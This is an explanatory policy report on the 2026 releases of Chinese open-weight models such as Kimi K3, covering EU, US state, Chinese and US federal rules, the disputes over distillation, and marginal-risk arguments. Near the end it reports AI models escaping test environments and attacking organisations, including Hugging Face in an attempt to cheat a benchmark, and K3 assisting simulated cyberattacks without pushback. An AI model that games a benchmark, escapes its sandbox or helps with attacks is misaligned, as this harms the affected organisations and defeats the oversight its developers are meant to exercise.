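|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 16 trillion | 160 trillion |
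| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | 95 billion | 17.5 trillion | 175 trillion |
| Muse Spark Open | 42 billion | 40 trillion | 397 trillion |

Moonshot's disclosures about its earlier models suggest that K3 is above the European threshold of 10^25 calculations. The company trained K2, which has 32 billion active parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens. That took about 3 × 10^24 calculations, less than a third of the threshold. Training K3 on the same number of tokens would have taken 9.7 × 10^24, 3% below the threshold. Moonshot made K2.5 by training K2 on roughly 15 trillion more tokens. Training K3 on the combined total would have taken 1.9 × 10^25, almost twice the threshold.

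K3 therefore very probably passed 10^25. The formula covers only the main training run, but the Commission also counts later training and the computing used to generate artificial training data. Even if Moonshot had trained K3 on no more text than K2, these additions could easily have made up the missing 3%. The Commission accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error, so a developer that close to the threshold would be unwise to assume its model was below it.

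If K3 did pass the threshold, publishing it under even the most permissive licence would not have exempted it. The upload date would not affect the documentation Moonshot owes or its need for a representative.

### What the largest models owe, and when

Some duties for models with systemic risk start before any launch. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers, including those of open-source models, must notify the Commission when they develop such a model and take steps to keep it safe and secure. The Act gives them two weeks to notify, starting when the model crosses the threshold or when the provider knows that it will. A developer usually chooses the model's size and the amount of training text before training starts, so it can often estimate by then whether the model will cross the threshold.

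The provider also has to test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. The date the weights are published does affect the duty to prevent theft. Signatories to the Commission's code of practice, a voluntary way to comply with the Act, commit to protecting a model's weights until the public can download them or the developer has securely deleted them, so weights that are only promised still need full protection.

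Once the weights are uploaded, other companies can also become providers. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^25 calculations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24 calculations, more than Moonshot used for K2's entire main training run. A bank that fine-tunes K3 on its own documents will use far less than that.

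The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, as the Commission notes in *Learn more about guidelines providers general purpose AI models*, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Moonshot launched and uploaded K3 before enforcement began, and Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max the day after it did. Moving earlier gave Moonshot little advantage, because the duties already applied to it and the Commission could act on any continuing breach once enforcement began. Developers that offered a model in the EU before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

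The amendments to the Act that the EU's institutions negotiated in 2026 mainly concern high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing many of the rules for these systems, but it did not propose changing the conditions of the open-source exemption.

The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This second power is most useful before the weights are published, because afterwards the Commission could still stop a company from offering the model commercially but could not recall downloaded copies.

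### California and New York

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers "frontier models", defined as those trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the European threshold. The law defines deploying a model as making it available to someone else to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Giving it to an outside group mainly for testing does not count.

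A hosted launch meets this definition because customers can use the model, even though they cannot copy it. The developer must publish a transparency report before or at launch. The report must cover the model's intended uses, any general restrictions on its use, the languages it supports and its release date. A developer whose annual revenue, including its affiliates', is over $500 million must also summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of outside evaluators.

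SB 53 does not define "release date" or specify which date to give when the API and the weights come out on different days. A developer could correctly give the hosted launch date, but that would mislead a reader who wanted to know when the weights became public. Another part of the law requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect "unreleased model weights" from theft or tampering. A model can therefore be deployed under SB 53 while its weights are still unreleased.

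The law is unclear on whether the later upload requires a second report. A developer must report on each new frontier model and each "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A published checkpoint identical to the hosted one is neither, so the first report is probably enough. This is odd, because uploading the weights changes the risks far more than many model updates do. The first report might have described request filters and account bans, for example, which do not apply to a downloaded copy.

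A changed checkpoint is more likely to need its own report. Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training before publishing it, and Alibaba removed the part of Qwen3.8-Max that processes images. If models like these were above the threshold, their developers would have to decide whether the changes were "substantial", which SB 53 does not define. A cautious developer would publish a new report with the weights and explain which original safeguards no longer apply.

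Few models with promised weights have come near SB 53's threshold. To reach it, K3 would have needed 160 trillion training tokens, about ten times what Moonshot used for K2, and Muse Spark Open would have needed almost 400 trillion. Computing for later training also counts and may be substantial, but it would have to be very large to close those gaps. K3 could therefore fall outside SB 53 but still be subject to the European rules for systemic risk. More of these models will approach the threshold as developers train larger ones.

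New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it in 2026 to bring it close to California's law, with the same compute threshold and a similar duty to publish information before deployment. It is stricter about incidents, which developers must generally report within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in immediate danger. A developer that launches a hosted model in December 2026 and uploads the same weights in January will have to work out whether the upload is a new deployment under New York's law as well as California's.

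Neither state's law requires a developer to publish promised weights. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company would not violate that prohibition just by missing a release date, but it could if it also described safety tests it had not done.

### Federal bills and the time for a court to act

Congress was still debating federal rules for frontier models in autumn 2026. In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, which could affect the definitions of deployment in California and New York law.

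Requiring the government to go to court protects developers from officials who dislike a company or overestimate a danger. For a hosted model, this need not make the public much less safe, because a judge's order can still stop further use weeks after the launch. But an order against releasing weights has to come before the upload. The waiting periods for K3, Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 were between nine and 14 days, during which the government would have had to test each model, gather evidence and persuade a judge. American courts can issue temporary orders within days, but gathering the evidence may take longer. CAISI, the government's testing centre, took 34 days from GLM-5.3's launch to publish its findings.

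Testing the model before launch would ease this problem. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would prohibit developers from deploying the most advanced models unless they took part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. The government would then already know something about a model on the day it launched. But every covered developer would have to take part, including those whose models turned out to be harmless.

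The government has already acted quickly against a hosted model. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, reported in June that the government had stopped Anthropic from offering its Mythos and Fable 5 models to people who were not US nationals. Anthropic could comply because it controlled every account. Gordon adds that the decision might lead more customers to adopt open models, including Chinese ones.

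An earlier US export rule covered only unpublished weights. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which would have required licences to export the weights of some advanced closed models, depending on the destination. A model with promised weights would have counted as closed until its developer published them. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the department announced that it was withdrawing the framework.

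### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls with a similar exception. The commerce and science ministries want to add 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of exports that are prohibited or need a licence. Of these, 23 are AI technologies, and the rest are for biotechnology and solar power. The consultation ends on 15 November, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

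A large model needs a licence under the draft if it meets any one of three conditions, according to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*:

- its training took at least 10^26 calculations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks among the ten most capable models in the world

The second condition applies to total parameters, so K3 qualifies with 2.8 trillion, although it uses only 104 billion at a time. A mixture-of-experts model can therefore meet the Chinese threshold with far less training compute than the first condition requires.

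Other restrictions apply to models of any size, depending on their training data or use. 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, explains that developers could not export models trained on what China classes as "core data" and would need a licence to export those trained on "important data", a less sensitive class. The draft would also ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and require a licence to export technology that uses AI to find software flaws.

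The ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. The state news agency Xinhua published the ministry's explanation in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026). A foreign customer who uses a restricted model through an API, app or website receives answers but not the technology, so the controls do not apply. Installing the same model on a customer's computers abroad counts as an export. If a Chinese company installs it on its own overseas cloud, where the ministry considers the risk easier to control, the company can get an automatic licence.

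荣 traces the focus on transfers partly to Manus, an AI agent company that developed its technology in China and moved to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy it that December, but Chinese regulators blocked the purchase in April 2026, and Manus confirmed in August that the deal was off. The draft would let the government control such technology before a company moves it abroad or sells it.

### Why the upload date matters in China

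The draft export controls treat technology that is already public differently from technology a company plans to make public. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that models developers have already open-sourced are outside the controls, while future open-source releases can get an automatic licence. The ministry describes this licence as close to immediate, since a company can go ahead once it files its application.

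A model with promised weights stays in the second group until the weights are uploaded, even if thousands of foreigners already use it through an API. For example, a Chinese company might launch a model with 2.4 trillion parameters on 1 March and promise the weights for 20 March. If the final catalogue takes effect on 10 March, the company will need a licence for the upload. It would have needed none if it had uploaded the same weights on 9 March.

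荣 applied the draft to real models, with these results:

| Model | Does it meet a condition for control? | Published weights? | Effect of the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Yes, over 2 trillion parameters | Yes | The published version is exempt |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Yes, over 2 trillion parameters | Yes, for the text-only version | The published version is exempt |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Yes, among the top ten, though it has only 1.6 trillion parameters | Yes, under the MIT licence | Exempt |
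| ERNIE 5.0, from the Chinese company Baidu | Yes, over 2 trillion parameters | No | Not exempt |

The Qwen row needs care because Alibaba never published the weights of its September update. Alibaba would probably need a licence to install that update on a foreign bank's servers, because it could not rely on having published the August text model.

K3's exemption also shows that "open-source" has a looser meaning here than in European law. 荣 counts K3 and Qwen as open although both licences restrict large hosts, which would disqualify them under the Commission's guidelines. This reading makes sense for export control, since anyone abroad can already download the files and a licence condition doesn't change that. But it is a journalist's reading of a draft, and the ministries could define the term more narrowly in the final text.

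DeepSeek-V4-Pro is on the list only because of its ranking, and rankings change much faster than parameter counts. A smaller model could rank ninth in the world when its hosted version launches and eleventh when its developer uploads the weights. If the ministries use the ranking on the day of export, waiting to upload them could remove the need for a licence.

### Registration before export

One part of the Chinese plan took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any of the listed technologies, a requirement that will last until the final catalogue replaces it. 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) quotes the ministry as saying that it wants to gauge demand for such exports and guard against risks.

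The first known cases were reported on 22 October, six days after the rule took effect. 玉渊谭天 reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and then completed their open-source releases and licensing abroad. English-language coverage made the requirement sound stricter. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) described state approval, and Stan (2026) wrote in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* that the companies had been cleared. The interim rule only requires registration, so "approval" probably overstates what the ministry did. All three accounts rely on the same CCTV-linked source, which had an interest in showing that the rules were easy to follow.

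Kimi K3.1 Pro's 12-day wait fell entirely within the interim regime. Moonshot describes the model as "3T-class", so it should be well above the 2-trillion-parameter limit, and the company would have had to register before the upload. If Moonshot did register, doing so does not seem to have caused much delay, since K3's wait was about as long in July, when no such rule existed.

For now, the difference between an exempt model and a promised one may be only some paperwork. It could matter more later because the government can change the terms of a licence or stop granting it automatically. AsiaOne's article of 17 October cites a July Reuters report that Chinese officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones. A customer abroad waiting for promised weights bears that risk until the developer uploads them.

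The automatic licence may also be unavailable for some models. A lawyer quoted by 玉渊谭天 explains that companies can apply to export restricted technologies but may not export prohibited ones. This does not affect GLM-5.3, because Z.ai published its weights seven weeks before the draft. A successor that is better at hacking might need a licence or fall under the ban on technology for generating malicious code.

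This gives developers a reason to upload early. If a company spends an extra month testing a dangerous model, new rules could take effect before it publishes, while a less careful rival that has already published its weights would be exempt. The ministries could reduce this incentive by giving developers that announced a release date before the rules changed a fixed period to finish testing and publish under the old terms. They would then have to decide which promises were specific enough to count.

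## The United States dispute over Chinese open-weight models

Kimi K3's hosted launch on 16 July 2026 set off an argument in Washington over whether the government should limit the use of Chinese open-weight models. For the next 11 days only Moonshot had the weights, and everyone involved knew that it planned to publish them by 27 July, but nobody stopped the upload. American businesses could still download and run K3 in early December, although by then the government had tightened its controls on AI chips and Congress was considering bans on Chinese models in federal systems.

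### From the launch to the first threats

The Trump administration had weighed action against Chinese models well before K3. On Monday 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) described four ideas from 2025:

- The Commerce Department could put Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, which would effectively cut off American access to their products without a licence.
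- The National Security Agency and the White House's cyber office could publish a security advisory to discourage companies from using the models.
- An executive order could let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.
- The Commerce Department could use its powers over supply chains against the models.

Officials who worried about slowing innovation blocked all four. Some of those officials had since left the government, and K3 gave supporters of restrictions a reason to try again. Axios relied on unnamed sources. One complained that leading AI companies or their allies approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models.

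David Sacks, the outside White House adviser, drew the opposite lesson from K3. In June, Anthropic had proposed letting the government block frontier models that failed independent safety tests. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) describes his first reaction as a reply to that proposal: China would never adopt such a system, so American developers would lose ground while they waited for approval.

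Over the weekend of 18 July, Dean Ball joined the dispute with a long post on X. Ball had advised Trump on AI and had recently become OpenAI's head of strategic futures. He was surprised that China still allowed the release of models this good. He also guessed that the administration would eventually discourage American companies from using them by creating "large amounts of regulatory risk", as Business Insider quotes him. This strategy doesn't require a ban, because if a bank's lawyers think a Chinese model might become illegal next year, they will advise the bank not to build on it now.

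Sacks replied that regulation should rest on evidence, not on "the deliberate exploitation of fear and uncertainty", according to The AI Daily Brief. He also accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competitors. Ball had made a prediction, not a formal proposal, but he worked for a company that would gain customers if the prediction came true.

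Xi Jinping endorsed open-source AI the same week, in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. His government, the only one with direct power over Moonshot, was now publicly in favour of releases like K3. Lambert knew of no earlier public comment on open-source AI by a senior Chinese leader, and he took the speech as a sign that Beijing saw no serious danger in current models. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) notes that Xi also called for human control of AI, but considers China's aims as competitive as America's.

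### The accusations against Moonshot

On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones. This principle was hard to apply because the United States had no detailed safety standards for its own models, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) pointed out.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, made much more specific charges the next day. He wrote on X that Moonshot ran a "sophisticated internal platform" for distilling American models on a large scale, switched access methods to avoid detection, and used Anthropic's Fable 5 to build K3. According to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), he also said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which American companies may not sell to Chinese firms, and had used more of them in Thailand.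 Chow (2026) noted in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable 5's outputs had gone into K3.

Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, answered on Thursday that Anthropic had made Fable 5 public on 1 July, about two weeks before K3 came out. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes his joke that training a new frontier model in 15 days must be a world record. This is a good reply to the claim that Moonshot built K3 from Fable 5, but a weaker one to the wider charge, which covered American models in general. A developer can also add another model's answers late in training. Anthropic had also been offering Fable 5 in June, before the government restricted it, so the window may have been longer than Xian allowed.

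Several AI experts objected that a model's outputs have no copyright, so using them is not theft of intellectual property. Even if they are right, Moonshot may have broken Anthropic's terms of service or disguised who was sending the requests, which is closer to what Kratsios alleged.

Estimates of how much distillation helped also differed. Lambert judged that it had contributed relatively little to K3, if anything. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that it could bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones. Later evidence gives Amodei's view some support. In November, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.ai was behind schedule on its next flagship, GLM-5.5, partly because of better defences against distillation. The claim comes from one unnamed person and concerns a different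 company, but if correct, it implies that Z.ai gained something from distillation.

The chip charges raise two legal questions. Since November 2023, companies have needed a licence to export advanced chips to a business with its headquarters in China, even if the chips go to another country. The Commerce Department repeated this rule in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. If Moonshot obtained GB300 servers without a licence, a supplier probably broke the rule. It is less clear whether renting time on someone else's chips in Thailand was legal. When the government restricted such access in November, the chairman of the House committee on China praised it for closing a loophole, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). This suggests that renting was not clearly illegal in July. Moonshot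 has not disclosed which chips it used.

Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) makes the more basic objection that the alleged offences, fraudulent API access and chip smuggling, have nothing to do with open weights. Both could have happened, and would have been just as wrong, if Moonshot had kept K3 closed.

### The industry letter

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, shared an open letter in his first post on X on Friday 24 July, three days before the weights were due. Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 companies among the original signatories, including Microsoft and Palantir. Huang became the letter's best-known supporter, but Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with organising it. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, but Anthropic had not.

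The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), compared open weights with the open-source software that now runs most of the internet. The signatories argued that open models let small organisations use advanced AI at a reasonable price, increase competition, and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They accepted that nobody can recall published weights, but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' own, and that relying on a few closed models leaves society exposed if one of them fails. They asked the government to provide computing power for start-ups and researchers, and warned against "premature restrictions". They defended distillation as a normal technique but accepted targeted legal action against unlawful copying from closed models, so the letter did not excuse what Kratsios had alleged.

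Many signatories stood to gain. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Nvidia benefits from every model that creates demand for its chips. Cloud companies can sell access to open models that others paid to train.

OpenAI's signature is harder to explain. Latent Space's *Much ado about Open Weights* (2026) relays a *New York Times* report that OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied regulators for limits on open models, especially Chinese ones. But the day before the letter, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had told reporters that "having more models is a good thing". Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) took this as opposition to a ban, though he did not say so directly. OpenAI wanted a national framework for testing models, and the letter allowed for one, so the company could sign without changing its policy.

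By the day K3's weights came out, Amodei had written that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights. He argued that preventing American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for stricter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

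He agreed with much of the letter, but not with its claim that wide access helps defenders. He thought wide access was at least as likely to give attackers the advantage, especially in biology. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, whereas developing and distributing a defence could take years.

### What the deadline changed

Because Moonshot had named a date for the upload, others could plan around it. The British and American testing institutes published a joint assessment of the hosted K3 on 23 July, four days before the upload (Callahan, 2026, *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops 'Without Pushback'*). Hosting companies prepared their servers, and Latent Space lists Baseten, Modal, Together and DigitalOcean among those offering K3 on the first day. From then on, a ban would have hurt American companies and their customers as well as Moonshot. Investors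 also knew when other businesses could start selling the model. That mattered to OpenAI and Anthropic, which were preparing to go public and could earn less if customers moved to open models.

Officials had until the promised date to act, but they had no means of preventing publication. The government had been able to restrict Fable 5 in June because Anthropic is an American company, but Moonshot and its files were in China. The government might have ordered Hugging Face, an American company, to refuse the upload, but Moonshot could have used Alibaba's site, ModelScope, and a single public copy would have been enough to make the weights available. New chip restrictions could not have helped either, because Moonshot had already trained the model.

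Only the Chinese government could have ordered Moonshot to keep K3 closed. A threat of sanctions might have persuaded the company to wait, but after Xi's speech it had political support at home for publishing, and open weights had brought it much of its attention abroad.

After the upload, the United States could still limit use at home in several ways:

| Measure | What it could limit | What it would miss | Status by early December 2026 |
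|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Business with Moonshot, including the agreements that large hosts need under K3's licence | Copies that people already had | Not used as of mid-October, and no later use known |
| Security advisory | Use by cautious companies | Anyone who ignored it | None known |
| Liability for hosts | Access through American cloud companies | Private copies and foreign hosts | Not known to be in force |
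| Procurement ban | Use by federal agencies and their suppliers | The rest of the economy | In two bills before Congress |
| Chip controls | Training of later Chinese models | K3 itself | Tightened in November |

The government could forbid hosting agreements fairly easily, but a general ban on use would be very hard to enforce. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* points out that regulators have little ability to see which model a company runs on its own computers. Companies also fine-tune and compress models, and train new ones on their outputs. After several rounds of this, it is hard to say whether the resulting model is Chinese or American.

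### What the government did by December

In early August the White House completed a voluntary framework for reviewing closed models before release. The framework does not restrict open models once they are out, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. Policy on Chinese models remained undecided.

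Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had still not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. Companies had acted faster. That month Anthropic said it had banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, and that new defences had cut the amount of reasoning text copiers could extract by 90 to 99%. It admitted that these measures cost it revenue and sometimes inconvenienced legitimate users. Sacks suggested that such defences made government action less urgent.

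Congress focused on the government's own use of Chinese models. Two members of the House introduced the China FIREWALL Act on 1 October. It would ban federal agencies from using AI models from "foreign entities of concern" and from buying software that relies on them, with limited exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research.

The Senate's draft defence bill has a similar ban for the Department of Defense. It names ten developers, including Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and also covers models substantially derived from theirs by fine-tuning, distillation or merging. That would close a loophole, but officials would have to prove where a model came from. Neither bill was law when Zhou wrote.

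On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued the most forceful measure, a rule on chips in overseas data centres. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the department skipped the usual public comment period. The rule is meant to stop companies from China and other countries under US arms embargoes from training advanced models on American chips abroad. It also requires new licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, the country in Kratsios's accusation. According to The Business Times, Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing overseas. Z.ai had hoped to release GLM-5.5 by the end of the year but may now need until 2027.

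The rule is closer to the first of Amodei's three requests than to any proposal about open weights. It would slow a closed Chinese model just as much as an open one, and it does not affect weights already published.

Ball's prediction was partly right. Even if neither passes, the bills create a reason to avoid Chinese models, particularly for companies that sell to the government. But the number of K3 hosts on OpenRouter more than doubled between July and late November despite the risk.

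### Measuring what a release adds

Researchers had disagreed about marginal risk long before K3. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues complained that many studies showed only that someone could misuse an open model. They thought a useful study should compare the model with what attackers already had, such as search engines and closed models. They proposed six steps for making this comparison and found existing research too weak to establish the marginal risk of open models.

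In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, reached a similar view in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. It concluded that the evidence did not justify restrictions then but could not rule out future ones. It advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act. The government has partly followed this advice. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, lists evaluations of four Chinese open-weight models from 2026: DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

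The six steps can be applied to K3's hacking skills:

| Step | Applied to K3 in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | A criminal uses K3 to break into a company's network |
| Existing risk | GLM-5.2 was already free to download, and stronger closed models were on sale |
| Existing defences | Software updates, security staff, and refusals and account bans by closed developers |
| Evidence of added risk | K3 was better than GLM-5.2 at hacking and completed a simulated attack on a network once in ten attempts |
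| Ease of defending | Ordinary security measures work against many attacks, but not everyone takes them |
| Uncertainty | The simulated network was deliberately vulnerable, and the testers gave K3 a way in |

The results in the fourth row come from the joint government assessment, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports the one success, on the same simulated network that GLM-5.2 had only partly completed. The joint assessment found K3 well below the newest closed models both on this test and at building exploits. UK AISI notes that its simulated networks lack the active defenders and security tools of well-protected real ones, so success in one does not mean that K3 could break into a bank.

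K3 also helped with the attacks without resistance, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The hosted model's refusals were therefore already ineffective, so publishing the weights removed fewer working safeguards than one might assume. But Moonshot did lose the ability to ban an attacker or add better safeguards later, so the upload probably added a modest risk.

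Anthropic had also made a marginal-risk argument in June, when the government restricted Fable 5. According to The Next Web, the company said the capability behind the order was widely available in other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. About 100 cybersecurity leaders also called on the government to reverse the order. If the argument held for Fable 5, it held at least as well for K3, which was weaker at hacking. The important difference is that Anthropic could still withdraw Fable 5 if the argument turned out to be wrong.

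On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to models. The agency described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

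The report is good evidence that open models help real attackers. It does not show how much of the rise open models caused, because some of the same people could have used resold access instead. It also does not single out K3. The rise began within weeks of the releases of K3, Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3, which is consistent with those models contributing to it, but attackers' tools were improving at the same time.

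### How the arguments hold up

An incident in July illustrates the case for publishing weights freely. Closed OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Commercial closed models refused to analyse the attack logs, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run itself. Defenders have a strong reason to want their own copy of a model when their supplier can refuse to help or is itself involved in the incident.

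Open weights also help researchers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem", because scientists can study and modify open models more freely than closed ones. And if several companies can offer the same model, no single developer decides who may use advanced AI or for what.

The Hugging Face incident is weaker support for publishing the best models immediately. GLM-5.2 was good enough for the job even though its hacking skills were months behind the frontier. Developers of closed models could also give trusted defenders versions that refuse fewer requests, though a company under attack may not have time to apply for access.

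Lambert would keep open models several months behind the best closed ones. Closed developers would encounter new dangers first, while they could still switch a model off, and the public would get most of the benefits of open weights soon afterwards. He thinks releasing a model far ahead of all others would be dangerous, but he opposes bans on open models because people will eventually reproduce any capability. This position fits the evidence on K3 well, because closed models had already reached K3's level and defenders had had some time to prepare.

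Its weakness is that nobody is responsible for maintaining the delay. The delay exists because Chinese developers have had fewer chips and less money, and it could vanish if one of them found a better method. The November chip rule may lengthen it, but no American rule would prevent a developer that caught up anyway from publishing. A delay of a few months can also be too short, as the attacks on Firefox with GLM-5.3 showed.

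Supporters of restrictions on Chinese models have reason to distrust them, because nobody can read trillions of weights and confirm that the developer has not trained the model to behave differently in certain situations. A government may not want a rival power's model running its payroll system, just as it would not let the rival run the system itself. If the distillation charges are true, Chinese companies have also saved money by copying the work of American companies and then undercut them. These arguments support bans in sensitive government systems, where officials know what software they are buying.

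These arguments give much weaker support to an economy-wide ban. Criminals would ignore it, while American defenders would lose models like the one Hugging Face used. Lambert warns that attackers abroad could then test American systems with capable models that lack safeguards, while the best models available in the United States would refuse many security tasks. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models* argues for testing Chinese models before and after release instead. Chatham House advises Britain not to copy any new American restrictions.

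A ban would do less harm now than in July, when there were few American alternatives. Beam, Muse Spark Open and Amazon's Ergo have come out since October, so a company that had to give up K3 would have more choice. These models are still well behind the best Chinese ones, and a ban would remove much of the competition that might push their developers to improve them.

Nobody can undo a release, so people who want to keep the strongest models closed do not need to show that open models have already caused a disaster. Amodei's biology example is the most persuasive, because developers can fix a software flaw in days, but a vaccine may take a year or more to reach everyone. He would use tests to decide which models are too dangerous instead of assuming that openness is the problem.

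Closed models have had serious failures too. Just Security reports that Anthropic's models also escaped onto the internet and attacked three organisations, and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic noticed its incident until days or weeks later. Keeping weights private is useful only if the developer watches what the model does. Both companies also earn their money from closed models, so neither should judge which rivals' models are too dangerous to publish.

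The joint assessment of K3 covered only hacking, so it cannot settle the disagreement about biology. The two governments completed and published it within the 11-day wait, and they could also have tested biology in that time. Even if the results had been frightening, Moonshot and Beijing would still have decided whether to release the weights. Amodei accepts that testing would have to include China to be effective, and thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because China would be at risk from them too.
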